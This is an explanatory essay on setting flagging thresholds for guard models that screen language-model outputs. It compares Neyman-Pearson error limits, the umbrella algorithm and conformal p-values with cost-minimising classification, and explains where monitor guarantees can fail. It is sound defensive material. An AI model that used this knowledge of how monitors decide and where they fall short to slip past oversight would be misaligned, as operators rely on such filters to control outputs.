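# Hypothesis testing and binary classification as guides to flagging unsafe AI outputs

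## How an output is flagged and what can go wrong

Large language models sometimes write things that their operators do not want anyone to read, such as a stranger's home address or instructions for making a weapon. Training makes such outputs rarer but does not eliminate them, so many operators run a second system that screens the model's inputs, its outputs, or both. That system typically gives each text a score, and a person has to decide how high the score must be for the text to count as unsafe.

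Two traditions offer guidance on that decision. Hypothesis testing, as the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson formulated it in 1933, limits the rate of one kind of mistake and then looks for the procedure that detects the most within that limit. Binary classification, the usual approach in machine learning, sorts cases into two classes and aims for the fewest mistakes overall, or for the least expected harm when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The two can produce noticeably different filters from the same scores.

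### From output to action

The screening system is often a guard model, a model trained or prompted to judge whether text is safe. The first widely used ones were commercial services such as OpenAI's Moderation tool and Perspective. Open models such as Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma followed, according to *ProGuard* (2025).

Suppose a chatbot has drafted an answer to a user's question. The operator's software sends the draft to Llama Guard, whose first token (the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step) is either "safe" or "unsafe". The guard computes a probability for each possible token before it emits one, and the operator can read these probabilities. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models for local language use, turns the first token's probability into a score. If the token is "unsafe", the score is its probability; if it is "safe", the score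 is one minus its probability. A draft labeled "safe" with probability 0.7 scores 0.3. When "safe" and "unsafe" are the only candidates and the guard emits the more likely one, using the label alone amounts to applying a default threshold of 0.5 to the score.

Other guards let users set the threshold. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a model whose first token names a risk category. The token's probability serves as the confidence, and users can set a separate threshold for each category. The paper's experiments used 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses. At those thresholds, a text assigned a risk category with confidence 0.7 would count as unsafe if it came from a user but safe if it came from the chatbot.

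A flag can lead to different actions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that reads an output as the model writes it. It lists halting the generation, calling a stronger checker and bringing in a human reviewer as possible responses to an alarm. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) describes a guard for Bangla prompts. The guard refuses a prompt whose unsafe score is at least 0.43, sends a prompt to review when no label (unsafe, safe, or safe but sensitive) has a probability above 0.55, and allows the rest. In the experiments, prompts marked for review never reached the chatbot, so for the user "review" worked much like "refuse". Here "flag" covers both blocking and review.

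### Four results and the rates they define

A flagging decision can be called a mistake only if the output has a true label, and that label comes from somebody's policy. Policies differ enough that *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. With two labels (safe and unsafe) and two decisions (flag or don't flag), there are four possible results. The counts below are invented and assume a service that produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe.

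| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 (detections) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Safe | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 (correct passes) | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Three rates come from reading along the rows:

- The detection rate is the share of unsafe outputs that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Other names for it are recall, true positive rate and power.
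- The miss rate is the share of unsafe outputs that get through, here 20%. It is also called the false negative rate, and it always equals one minus the detection rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that the filter flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Many papers call it the false positive rate.

Prevalence, written π, is the share of all outputs that are unsafe, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe. The first column shows that 80 of the 278 flagged outputs are unsafe, so precision is about 29%. The filter wrongly flags only one safe output in fifty, but most of the outputs it flags are safe because safe outputs outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1.

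A filter's detection and false-alarm rates do not depend on the proportion of outputs that are unsafe, provided the safe and unsafe outputs each stay the same in character, but its precision depends heavily on that proportion. In the test set that Hassan and Hossain used, 204 of 354 prompts were unsafe, about 58%. A filter with the same 80% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate would reach a precision of 98% on that mix. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in a service where unsafe text is rare.

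A miss exposes a user or a third party to unsafe content, while a false alarm withholds a harmless answer from someone who asked for it, as *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, explains. *TWGuard* reports that false alarms in its own deployment substantially degraded the user experience and raised maintenance costs.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold on the same detector flags fewer safe outputs but misses more unsafe ones. A simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) draws scores from two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centred at 0 and the other at 2. If the first curve represents safe outputs and the second unsafe ones, a threshold of 1 flags 16% of the safe outputs and 84% of the unsafe ones. Raising the threshold to 1.64 cuts the false-alarm rate to 5%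 but also lowers the detection rate to 64%. At 2.33, the false-alarm rate is 1% and the detection rate is 37%.

A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots all these pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. Each point on the curve is one threshold, and the curve runs from a filter that flags nothing to one that flags everything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) calls a guard "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output, "permissive" if it passes every permitted one and "exact" if it does both. A filter that flags everything is trivially sound, and one that flags nothing is trivially permissive. An exact guard would sit in the top left corner of the plot, where the detection rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero. If the scores carry no information, the curve follows the diagonal.

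How close a curve comes to that corner depends on the score, and no choice of threshold can make up for a poor score. Schirmer and colleagues tried two scores for spotting wrong solutions to mathematics problems by the small language model Mistral-7B. One came from a separate model trained to grade each step of reasoning. The other was the lowest probability that Mistral itself had given to any token in the step, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. When the tolerated false-alarm rate was about 30%, monitors using the grading model's score detected more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those using Mistral's token probabilities detected about half.

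A single benchmark figure can hide the effect of the threshold. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results for a strict mode, which counts "controversial" texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. The usual summary is the F1 score, an average (the harmonic mean) of precision and detection rate. On the prompts in the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest model scores 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. Datasets follow different policies, so a threshold that suits one can be badly wrong for another.

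Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. This is useful for comparing scores, but an operator has to use one threshold to flag outputs. Li and Tong (2020) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing versus Machine-Learning Binary Classification* that the area evaluates a trained algorithm across all its thresholds, each of which is a separate decision rule.

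### The trouble with "type I error"

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the tester rejects only on strong evidence. For a safety filter, the null hypothesis might be "this output is safe", and flagging the output then means rejecting that hypothesis. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, which in this case means flagging a safe output. Failing to reject a false one is a type II error, which means letting an unsafe output through. The significance level, α, is the highest probability of a type I error that the tester will accept, often 5% by convention. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false.

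If the null hypothesis is that an output is safe, a type I error is a false alarm, a type II error is a miss, and power is the detection rate. Schirmer and colleagues use the terms this way. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) similarly takes "no hallucination" as its null hypothesis, where a hallucination is a made-up statement.

The theory does not require that default. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) chooses the null hypothesis by first deciding which of the two mistakes is more important to avoid, which he calls the error of the first kind. His example is an experiment on mice to find out whether a chemical causes cancer. The manufacturer most wants to avoid a false verdict of "carcinogenic", so its null hypothesis may well be that the chemical is harmless. A prospective customer most wants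 to avoid a false verdict of "harmless", and so takes "carcinogenic" as the null. A type I error for the manufacturer is therefore a type II error for the customer, and vice versa.

The literature on classifiers contains the same reversal. In *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018) sort Chinese social media posts and define type I error as labeling a relevant post, such as one about a real strike, as irrelevant, which is a miss in the table above. Tong and colleagues first equate type I error with the false positive rate, then give the example of a doctor declaring a cancer patient healthy, which most doctors would call a false negative. They can do this because they use the name for whichever error has priority. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a whole model fails too often to be deployed.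 Their null hypothesis is that it does, so their type I error is certifying an unsafe model.

A buyer therefore can't interpret a vendor's promise to keep type I error below 5% without knowing the null hypothesis. Numerical labels also differ between papers. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) labels malicious queries 1, whereas Schirmer and colleagues label safe outputs 1 and raise an alarm when the score drops below the threshold. It is safer to call the errors false alarms and misses, and to define the score so that higher always means more likely unsafe.

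### What there is to choose

For most safety filters, hypothesis testing and binary classification differ in the rule they use to set the threshold for flagging an output. Tong and colleagues explain that logistic regression, neural networks and most other popular classification methods first produce a number, and yield a decision only once someone sets a threshold on it. A filter in the hypothesis-testing tradition can use the same number.

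One rule limits a chosen error. If the operator limits false alarms, it reads: among all thresholds with a false-alarm rate of at most α, take the one with the highest detection rate. With a single score this is simply the lowest threshold that respects the limit. (An operator who fears misses more can limit those instead and keep false alarms as low as that allows.) The name for this is Neyman-Pearson classification. The other rule looks for the threshold that minimises total error:

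total error = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × miss rate

The second rule depends on prevalence, but the first does not. The filter in the table makes 198 + 20 = 218 errors in 10,000 outputs, a total error of 2.18%. Passing everything would make only 100 errors, so by error count the filter is worse than no filter. The filter is better if a miss is more than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm, which is why supporters of this approach often minimise expected cost rather than total error.

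The two rules can be compared on one set of data from cell biology. *Assessing the reliability of cellular decision making* treats a cell as a detector that must tell a strong chemical signal from a weak one. The score is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the cell's response is under one signal than under the other. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that this is the best score to threshold. For one type of mutant cell, minimising the average of the two error rates gives a false-alarm rate of 0.21 and a detection rate of 0.81, for an average error of 0.20. Capping false alarms at 0.10 lowers the detection rate to 0.67 and raises the average error to 0.215. Both results are points on the same ROC curve. Whether roughly halving the false alarms is worth losing 14 percentage points of detection depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

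The rules can also differ in what they guarantee. An operator can only estimate a filter's true error rates, using a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training and used only to set the threshold. A threshold that keeps the false alarm rate at 5% on those examples may produce a higher rate on future outputs. When a rule limits one type of error, the operator can build in a margin for this and state how likely the limit is to hold, whereas minimising total error does not by itself limit either type.

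## The case for limiting one error rate

A score can't show whether a particular output is unsafe. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, similarly doubted that a test based on probability could give valuable evidence about any single scientific hypothesis, so they looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run. Their example is a rule that rejects true hypotheses at most once in a hundred times and still rejects false ones often enough.

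If the null hypothesis is "this output is safe", such a rule flags at most one safe output in a hundred. It limits how often the filter makes this one kind of mistake over many outputs. It does not make a flagged output 99% likely to be unsafe, as the low precision of the filter in the earlier table showed. Supporters of error limits argue that an operator can keep a promise of this kind without knowing several things that other approaches require.

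### Reasons to fix a limit first

An operator who wants to minimise expected cost has to specify how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, doubt that anyone can say objectively how much worse it is to miss a malignant tumour than to flag a benign one. They note that the user must set one number either way, a cost ratio or an error limit, and recommend whichever the user can set more realistically. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, consider it morally unacceptable to weigh costs against benefits in medical diagnosis, and add that people may disagree about the costs. Any error limit implies some relative weighting of the two errors, but people can agree on a limit without agreeing on that weighting.

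Sometimes a practical constraint determines the limit. Scott and Nowak describe a network intrusion detector whose alerts go to human analysts, and suggest setting the false-alarm limit so that the number of alerts matches the staff available. The same could work for a chatbot. Suppose reviewers can read 200 of every 10,000 outputs, and the operator is confident that no more than 100 of those 10,000 are unsafe. A false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms, and correctly flagged outputs add at most 100 more, so the reviewers can keep up.

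The other advantage is that an error limit, unlike total error or expected cost, does not depend on prevalence. Labelled data are often a poor guide to prevalence. Scott and Nowak give the example of machine faults, where engineers have to break machines on purpose to obtain training data, so the share of faulty examples depends on their budget. Similarly, cancer is far more common at a cancer research institute than in the general population. Safety data have the same problem. More than half of the prompts in Hassan and Hossain's test set were unsafe, which is unlikely to be true of an ordinary chatbot's traffic.

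For the two bell curves from the previous section (safe scores centred at 0, unsafe scores at 2), the threshold that minimises total error depends heavily on how common unsafe outputs are. When half of all outputs are unsafe, that threshold is 1, and it detects 84% of unsafe outputs. When 1% are unsafe, it rises to about 3.3 and detects only about 10%. A 5% limit on false alarms gives a threshold of 1.64 and a detection rate of 64% in both cases. Giving misses more weight than false alarms would lower the error-minimising threshold, but the operator would then need roughly correct values for both the weights and the prevalence.

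A bad detector can also have a low total error when the class that matters is rare. Tong (2013), in *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification*, imagines a detector that misses half of all malignant tumours and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. If one tumour in a thousand is malignant, the detector's total error is about 1%. Any limit on the miss rate below 50% would rule it out.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

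Once the operator has fixed a limit, many different filters will satisfy it. Neyman and Pearson worked out which of them detects the most. Suppose for now that the operator knows how probable every possible output x is among safe outputs, written p₀(x), and among unsafe outputs, written p₁(x). The likelihood ratio is

L(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x)

Suppose a rule flags an output x when L(x) is above c, with c set so that the rule flags exactly a share α of safe outputs. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other rule with a false-alarm rate of α or less has a higher detection rate.

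A small invented case shows why. Suppose that outputs come in only four kinds and the false-alarm limit is 5%.

| Kind of output | Share of safe outputs | Share of unsafe outputs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| B | 4% | 40% | 10 |
| C | 4% | 20% | 5 |
| D | 91% | 10% | 0.11 |

Flagging a kind of output raises the false alarm rate by that kind's share of safe outputs, and raises the detection rate by its share of unsafe outputs. The likelihood ratio is the second share divided by the first, so it makes sense to flag the kinds with the highest ratios first and continue until the false alarm rate reaches the limit. This means flagging A and B, which gives a false alarm rate of exactly 5% and detects 70% of unsafe outputs. Flagging A and C also gives a false alarm rate of 5%, but detects only 50% of unsafe outputs.

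Neyman and Pearson prove the lemma by generalizing this comparison. They compare the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival that flags the same share of safe outputs. Outputs that both rules flag count equally for each, so the comparison depends only on those that one rule flags and the other doesn't. The group flagged only by the likelihood-ratio rule and the group flagged only by the rival contain the same share, s, of the safe outputs. Every output in the first group has a ratio above c, so that group contains at least c × s of the unsafe outputs. Every output in the rival's group has a ratio of c or less, so that group contains at most c × s. The rival therefore can't detect more unsafe outputs. A rival that flags fewer safe outputs can't either, because it could flag more outputs to match the likelihood-ratio rule's share without detecting fewer unsafe ones.

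If many outputs share the same score, a rule that flags either all or none of them may be unable to reach the error limit exactly. With a limit of 3% in the table, the best rule flags all of A and a random half of B. Scott and Nowak mention such randomised rules but leave them out of their analysis. Randomising matters little when scores vary almost continuously.

The lemma treats all mistakes of one kind as equally bad. Neyman and Pearson argue that only the frequency of errors matters, not which samples are misjudged. In a footnote, they allow that other considerations of value might matter if someone uses the accepted samples and discards the rejected ones. A safety filter does this when it shows users the outputs it passes and withholds the rest. Under the lemma, missing a mild insult counts the same as missing working instructions for a nerve agent. An operator who disagrees can set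 separate limits for different categories of harm, as long as the guard model scores them separately.

### From known probabilities to a learned score

Nobody knows p₀ and p₁ for text written by a language model. What makes the lemma useful anyway is that a filter needs only the order in which the likelihood ratio ranks outputs. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, state this as a corollary: any score that always rises when the ratio rises is just as good, because some threshold on it flags the same outputs. The logarithm of the ratio is one such score. Another is the probability that the output is unsafe, which Tong, Xia and colleagues write in terms of the ratio as

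P(unsafe given x) = π L(x) / (π L(x) + 1 − π)

The probability that an output is unsafe rises with its likelihood ratio L(x), whatever the prevalence π. A guard model that produced exactly the right probabilities would therefore rank outputs perfectly for both approaches. To minimise total error, the operator flags an output when this probability is above one half, or equivalently when L(x) is above (1 − π)/π, which is 99 at 1% prevalence. An operator with a false-alarm limit uses the same ranking but sets the threshold to meet that limit.

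Heng and Soh note that modern neural networks often give poorly calibrated probabilities. This matters less under an error limit, because if a guard is overconfident but ranks outputs correctly, the operator can set a different threshold without losing performance. But if the guard ranks outputs wrongly, the filter detects less than is possible under the lemma.

Neyman-Pearson classification applies the same aim to classifiers:

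minimise the miss rate, subject to false-alarm rate ≤ α

Both rates here are true rates, which the operator can only estimate. As Scott and Nowak explain, an unlucky sample can produce an arbitrarily bad classifier, so anyone who learns from data can promise to respect the limit only on average or with high probability. The high-probability version adds a second number, the violation probability δ:

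P(true false-alarm rate > α) ≤ δ

The probability is over draws of the calibration set. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, at least 95 of every 100 operators who follow the procedure with their own calibration sets should get a filter that wrongly flags at most 1% of safe outputs.

### Why meeting the limit on the calibration set is not enough

The obvious procedure is to choose the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of the safe calibration examples exceed. Tong and colleagues tested this by generating 1,000 data sets from the two bell curves. Each had 1,000 points, about half of them from the curve that represents safe outputs here. For each data set, they set a threshold that kept the observed false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Because they had chosen the curves, they could also calculate each threshold's true false-alarm rate. Only about half of the 1,000 thresholds had a true rate below 5%.

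They then tried five-fold cross-validation, a standard way to check a classifier on data it has not seen. It splits the examples into five parts, estimates the error on each and averages the results. Still, only about half of the classifiers met the limit. The simulation involved no training, so averaging over five parts of the same examples gives almost the same estimate as using them all together.

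An estimated error rate can be too high or too low. Some calibration sets happen to contain few high-scoring safe examples, which makes a low threshold look acceptable when it isn't. Someone who always picks the lowest threshold that passes leaves no margin for this, so the true rate exceeds the limit about half the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* that a more accurate estimate doesn't make violations less frequent, because its errors still fall on both sides. More data does make the violations smaller. With about 500 safe examples, the true rate usually lands within a percentage point or so of 5%, so many of the violations in the simulation must have been mild. An operator might reasonably accept a rate of 5.4%, but there is less room for that under a contract or regulation that sets a limit of 5%.

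A separate test set reduces the problem but does not remove it. In another simulation, Tong and colleagues built classifiers on one data set, measured their errors on a second, and used the resulting ROC curve to pick a classifier whose observed error was no more than 5%. About 30% of the classifiers chosen this way had a true error above 5%.

Default thresholds can do much worse. Liu and colleagues classify molecules by properties such as whether they cause mutations, and report that neural networks may exceed the desired error level in 70–90% of repeated experiments, even when their overall accuracy is high. The ordinary version of their own network splits cases at a probability of 0.5, which isn't set to meet any error limit. These results are therefore evidence against relying on a default threshold, but not against the networks' scores. Their proposed remedy keeps the network and changes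 the threshold.

### The umbrella algorithm

That remedy comes from Tong and colleagues, who call it an umbrella algorithm because it covers any method that produces a score. Earlier approaches needed more data than many applications have, or worked only under restrictive conditions, such as a small number of input features. The umbrella algorithm is simpler because it leaves the score alone and only has to choose one threshold. For a limit on false alarms, it works as follows:

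1. Split the safe examples at random into two halves. Train the detector on one half together with all the unsafe examples.
2. Score the other half, which contains n safe examples, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k from 1 to n, calculate the probability v(k) that using the k-th score as the threshold would break the limit.
4. Take the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ. Flag future outputs that score above the k-th score.

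An operator who already has a trained guard model can use all the safe examples for calibration, provided none of them were used to train the guard.

Step 3 looks impossible at first, because the operator doesn't know the true distribution of scores. The calculation turns out not to need it. Let q be the score that exactly a share α of all safe outputs exceed. A threshold below q flags too many safe outputs, and a threshold at or above q respects the limit. The k-th score lies below q only when at least k of the n calibration scores do. Each of them falls below q with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, just as a biased coin lands heads. The chance of at least k such "heads" is the tail of a binomial distribution:

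v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, so the same k works for a logistic regression and for a large guard model. If some scores are tied, the formula gives an upper bound, and the guarantee still holds.

Suppose there are 1,000 safe calibration examples, the limit is 1% and the allowed violation probability is 5%. On average, ten of the examples will score above q. If the operator sets the threshold so that exactly ten score above it, the observed false-alarm rate is 1%, but the true rate has a 58% chance of exceeding the limit. That chance falls to 6.6% with five examples above the threshold, which is still slightly too high, and to 2.9% with four. The algorithm therefore uses the 996th score as the threshold, which gives an observed false-alarm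 rate of 0.4%.

To be fairly sure that the true rate is below 1%, the operator has to aim for less than half that rate on the calibration set. The gap between the two rates narrows as the set grows. With 10,000 safe examples, the same calculation leaves 83 above the threshold, an observed rate of 0.83%.

When Tong and colleagues applied the algorithm to their 1,000 simulated data sets, with both α and δ at 5%, at least 95% of the classifiers met the limit. They also repeated the random split several times and combined the resulting classifiers by vote. In their experiments this kept the error under control and made the detection rate higher and steadier, but their proof covers only a single split.

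### How many examples a limit needs

The strictest threshold available to the algorithm is the highest calibration score, which corresponds to k = n. It breaks the limit only if all n safe examples happen to score below q, and the probability of that is (1 − α)^n. If even this probability is larger than δ, no rank will do. The calibration set therefore has to satisfy

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

Taking logarithms of both sides, and remembering that log(1 − α) is negative, gives

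n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, the minimum number of safe examples is 59 for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly three divided by the limit. Loosening δ helps less than loosening α. At a 5% limit, raising δ from 5% to 10% only cuts the minimum from 59 to 45.

These are bare minimums. With exactly 299 examples, the operator has to set the threshold at the highest score among the safe examples, so one odd but harmless example can raise it sharply. The filter would then miss many unsafe outputs.

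Safe outputs are usually plentiful enough to meet the minimum sample size for a false-alarm limit. A limit on misses is harder to support because the calibration examples have to be unsafe ones. Tong, Xia and colleagues give a medical example with 181 lung cancer patients, of whom only 31 had the rarer of two types. Limiting the error on that type to 5% would take 59 held-out patients with it, almost twice as many as the data set contains. They instead assume that the measurements in both groups follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, and calculate the threshold from that model. This removes the minimum, but the guarantee then depends on the assumption. Bell curves may describe some laboratory measurements reasonably well, but it is harder to see why they should describe a guard model's scores for unsafe text.

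Another response to scarce examples is to accept a looser limit. Tong and colleagues used data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities around the world. Only 60 of 6,365 observations came before the start of a state-led mass killing, and the researchers wanted to limit how often a detector missed one. For the best of the three detectors they tried, they judged that a 20% limit on misses, holding with 90% probability, was reasonable if political scientists could accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases. These error rates are high, but they reflect how little 60 examples can support. A classifier that minimised total error on the same data would tend to miss the killings, because the observations that preceded them make up less than 1% of the total.

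### Conformal p-values and guarantees that hold on average

A second method also starts from sorted calibration scores but makes a weaker promise. It belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that turn the output of any model into statements with a known error rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use it to detect data points that differ from a clean reference set. For a safety filter, the reference set is the n safe calibration examples. With higher scores meaning more likely unsafe, the conformal p-value of a new output with score s is

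p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means few safe examples scored as high as this output. The filter flags the output if p is at most α.

To see why this limits false alarms, suppose that the new output is safe and that its score is ranked with the n calibration scores from highest to lowest. If the outputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. When there are no ties, p is that place divided by n + 1. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 1%, the filter flags an output whose score ranks in the top ten of 1,001. The probability that it flags a safe output is therefore 10/1,001, or just under 1%.

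This argument is short and assumes very little, but its probability is over two random draws, the new output and the calibration set. An operator usually draws one calibration set and uses it for months. Bates and colleagues point out that the method is guaranteed to work only on average across researchers with different data sets, which may not satisfy any one of them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the same point about conformal prediction in general, where an average guarantee does not ensure that the error rate for a given calibration set is close to the target.

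For scores without ties, the true false-alarm rate follows a known distribution over calibration sets, called a Beta distribution. This makes it possible to compare the three ways of setting a 1% limit with 1,000 safe examples:

| Way of setting the threshold | Safe examples above it | True false-alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
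| Observed rate of 1% | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Conformal p-value of at most 1% | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| Umbrella algorithm with δ = 5% | 4 | 0.50% | 2.9% |

The conformal method brings the average error rate almost exactly to the 1% limit, but nearly half of its users still exceed that limit. This is expected because the method is designed to control the average, and individual users' rates fall both above and below it.

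How far the true error rate can exceed the limit depends mainly on the number of calibration examples multiplied by the limit. Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of the true rate is roughly one divided by the square root of that product. For 1,000 examples and a 1% limit, the product is 10 and the spread is about a third, so true rates of 0.7% or 1.3% are ordinary. Tight limits therefore need large calibration sets. With 1,600 examples, the true rate is very unlikely to exceed 12% under a 10% limit, but it can still exceed 1.5% under a 1% limit.

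Running a conformal method at a stricter level converts the average guarantee into the stronger one. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved with the same binomial reasoning that the method then meets the original limit with high probability. In the example above, flagging outputs with a p-value of at most 0.5% instead of 1% gives exactly the umbrella algorithm's threshold. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) calls such guarantees "PAC-style", after the phrase "probably approximately correct" from learning theory. The difference between the two methods is therefore how much margin the operator wants.

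Vovk also gives a simpler formula for the margin, based on a general inequality instead of the exact binomial, but it needs far more calibration examples when the error rate is small. For a 1% limit with δ at 5%, it needs about 15,000 before it works at all, compared with 299 for the exact calculation.

The calibration examples also have to come from the right class. Vovk describes a method that errs 5% of the time overall, but 10% of the time for men and never for women, and remarks that both men and women could object to calling 5% the probability of error. The imbalance could be far worse for a safety filter, since passing every output in the earlier table gave an overall error rate of only 1% while missing every unsafe output. Vovk solves this by calculating the p-value separately within each class. Comparing new outputs with safe examples only, as above, limits false alarms, and comparing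 them with unsafe examples limits misses.

The high-probability guarantee described so far still requires the operator to choose α before looking at the results. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that are valid at every level simultaneously, again with probability 1 − δ, so the operator can compare several limits before picking one. The adjustment makes flagging harder because it raises the p-values. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ at 10%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046, so the operator could not flag any output with a limit of 0.4%.

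The average guarantee may be enough for a company that recalibrates separately for hundreds of customers, since its lucky and unlucky calibration sets will balance out. A single operator with one filter can't rely on this averaging, so it has more reason to add the margin. The average guarantee requires only that the examples be exchangeable, but the binomial calculation behind the stronger guarantee requires calibration examples that are independent of one another. A hundred drafts from the same conversation would not meet that requirement. Both guarantees also assume that the labels are correct, that future outputs resemble the calibration set, and that each output is checked only once.

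### No promise about detection

An operator could satisfy either guarantee with a useless score. Suppose a detector gives each output a random number between 0 and 1. The umbrella algorithm, calibrated on 1,000 safe examples with a 1% limit, will set a threshold of about 0.995. The filter then flags about 0.5% of safe outputs, which is within the limit, but it also flags only about 0.5% of unsafe outputs and lets through about 199 of every 200.

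Tong and colleagues say that no one can establish an optimal rate for the second error without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Their algorithm finds the lowest justifiable threshold for a given score, and the detection rate then depends on that score. The Neyman-Pearson lemma guarantees the highest possible detection rate only for someone who knows the true likelihood ratio or has a score that ranks outputs in the same order.

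The safety margin also lowers the detection rate. On the two bell curves, a true false-alarm rate of exactly 1% would allow a detection rate of 37%. With 1,000 calibration examples, the umbrella algorithm sets a threshold whose false-alarm rate averages about 0.5%, where the detection rate is 28%. Collecting more safe examples would recover most of the difference, and may be cheaper than training a better detector.

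To know the detection rate, an operator has to measure it on held-out unsafe examples. Tong and colleagues provide a version of the ROC curve for this, which shows a lower and an upper bound on the detection rate at each false-alarm limit instead of a single estimate. In one of their simulations, a user would have had to accept a false-alarm limit of over 20% to miss no more than half of the cases. An operator can limit both error rates only if the score separates safe from unsafe outputs well enough for some threshold to meet both limits.

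## The case for minimising expected error or cost

Binary classification chooses the threshold that minimises the total harm from false alarms and missed unsafe outputs. A cap on false alarms limits how often the filter interferes with harmless requests, but it doesn't specify how much harm the filter should prevent. Supporters of classification argue that total harm is what operators ultimately care about, and that a fixed cap can lead to a threshold far from the one that minimises it.

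### The rule for a single output

Suppose the operator knows that an output has probability p of being unsafe. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and passing it is a mistake with probability p, so the operator should flag it when p is above one half. This is called the Bayes rule. Following it means choosing the action less likely to be a mistake for every output, so no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average.

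Few operators think the two mistakes are equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, therefore compares expected costs. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost λ, so that λ is the price of a miss counted in false alarms. Then

expected cost of flagging = 1 − p

expected cost of passing = λ × p

Flagging is cheaper when λp is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to

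p > 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 this is the Bayes rule again. With λ = 9 the threshold falls to 10%, and with λ = 99 it falls to 1%. It can therefore be right to withhold an output that is probably harmless. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Correct decisions can have costs too. Elkan's general formula accounts for them by comparing how much worse it is to flag a safe output than to pass it with how much worse it is to pass an unsafe output than to flag it. Suppose every flag goes to a reviewer whose time costs $1, and a missed unsafe output does $71 of harm. Catching it would still have cost $1, so missing it is $70 worse, and λ is 70. The operator should flag any output with more than a 1 in 71 chance of being unsafe, or about 1.4%. Multiplying every cost by the same amount leaves this threshold unchanged,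 so the operator needs only the ratio between the two differences.

The ratio can also vary between outputs. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $5,000 payment when it is above about 2.3%.

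A safety filter could work the same way. If missing an insult is as bad as 5 false alarms, the filter should flag any output with more than a 17% chance of being an insult. If missing instructions for a nerve agent is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, it should flag any output with more than a 0.01% chance of containing them. But the probabilities have to be accurate even when they are tiny. Checking that outputs rated 0.01% are unsafe one time in 10,000 would require labelling tens of thousands of them.

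### A million outputs

The two bell curves from the earlier sections (safe scores centred at 0, unsafe scores at 2) show how much depends on the price. Suppose a chatbot produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are unsafe, so prevalence is 0.1%. The likelihood ratio at score s is

L(s) = exp(2s − 2)

Combining the cost rule with the formula that turns a likelihood ratio into a probability gives a condition on the ratio:

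flag if L(s) > (1 − π) / (λπ)

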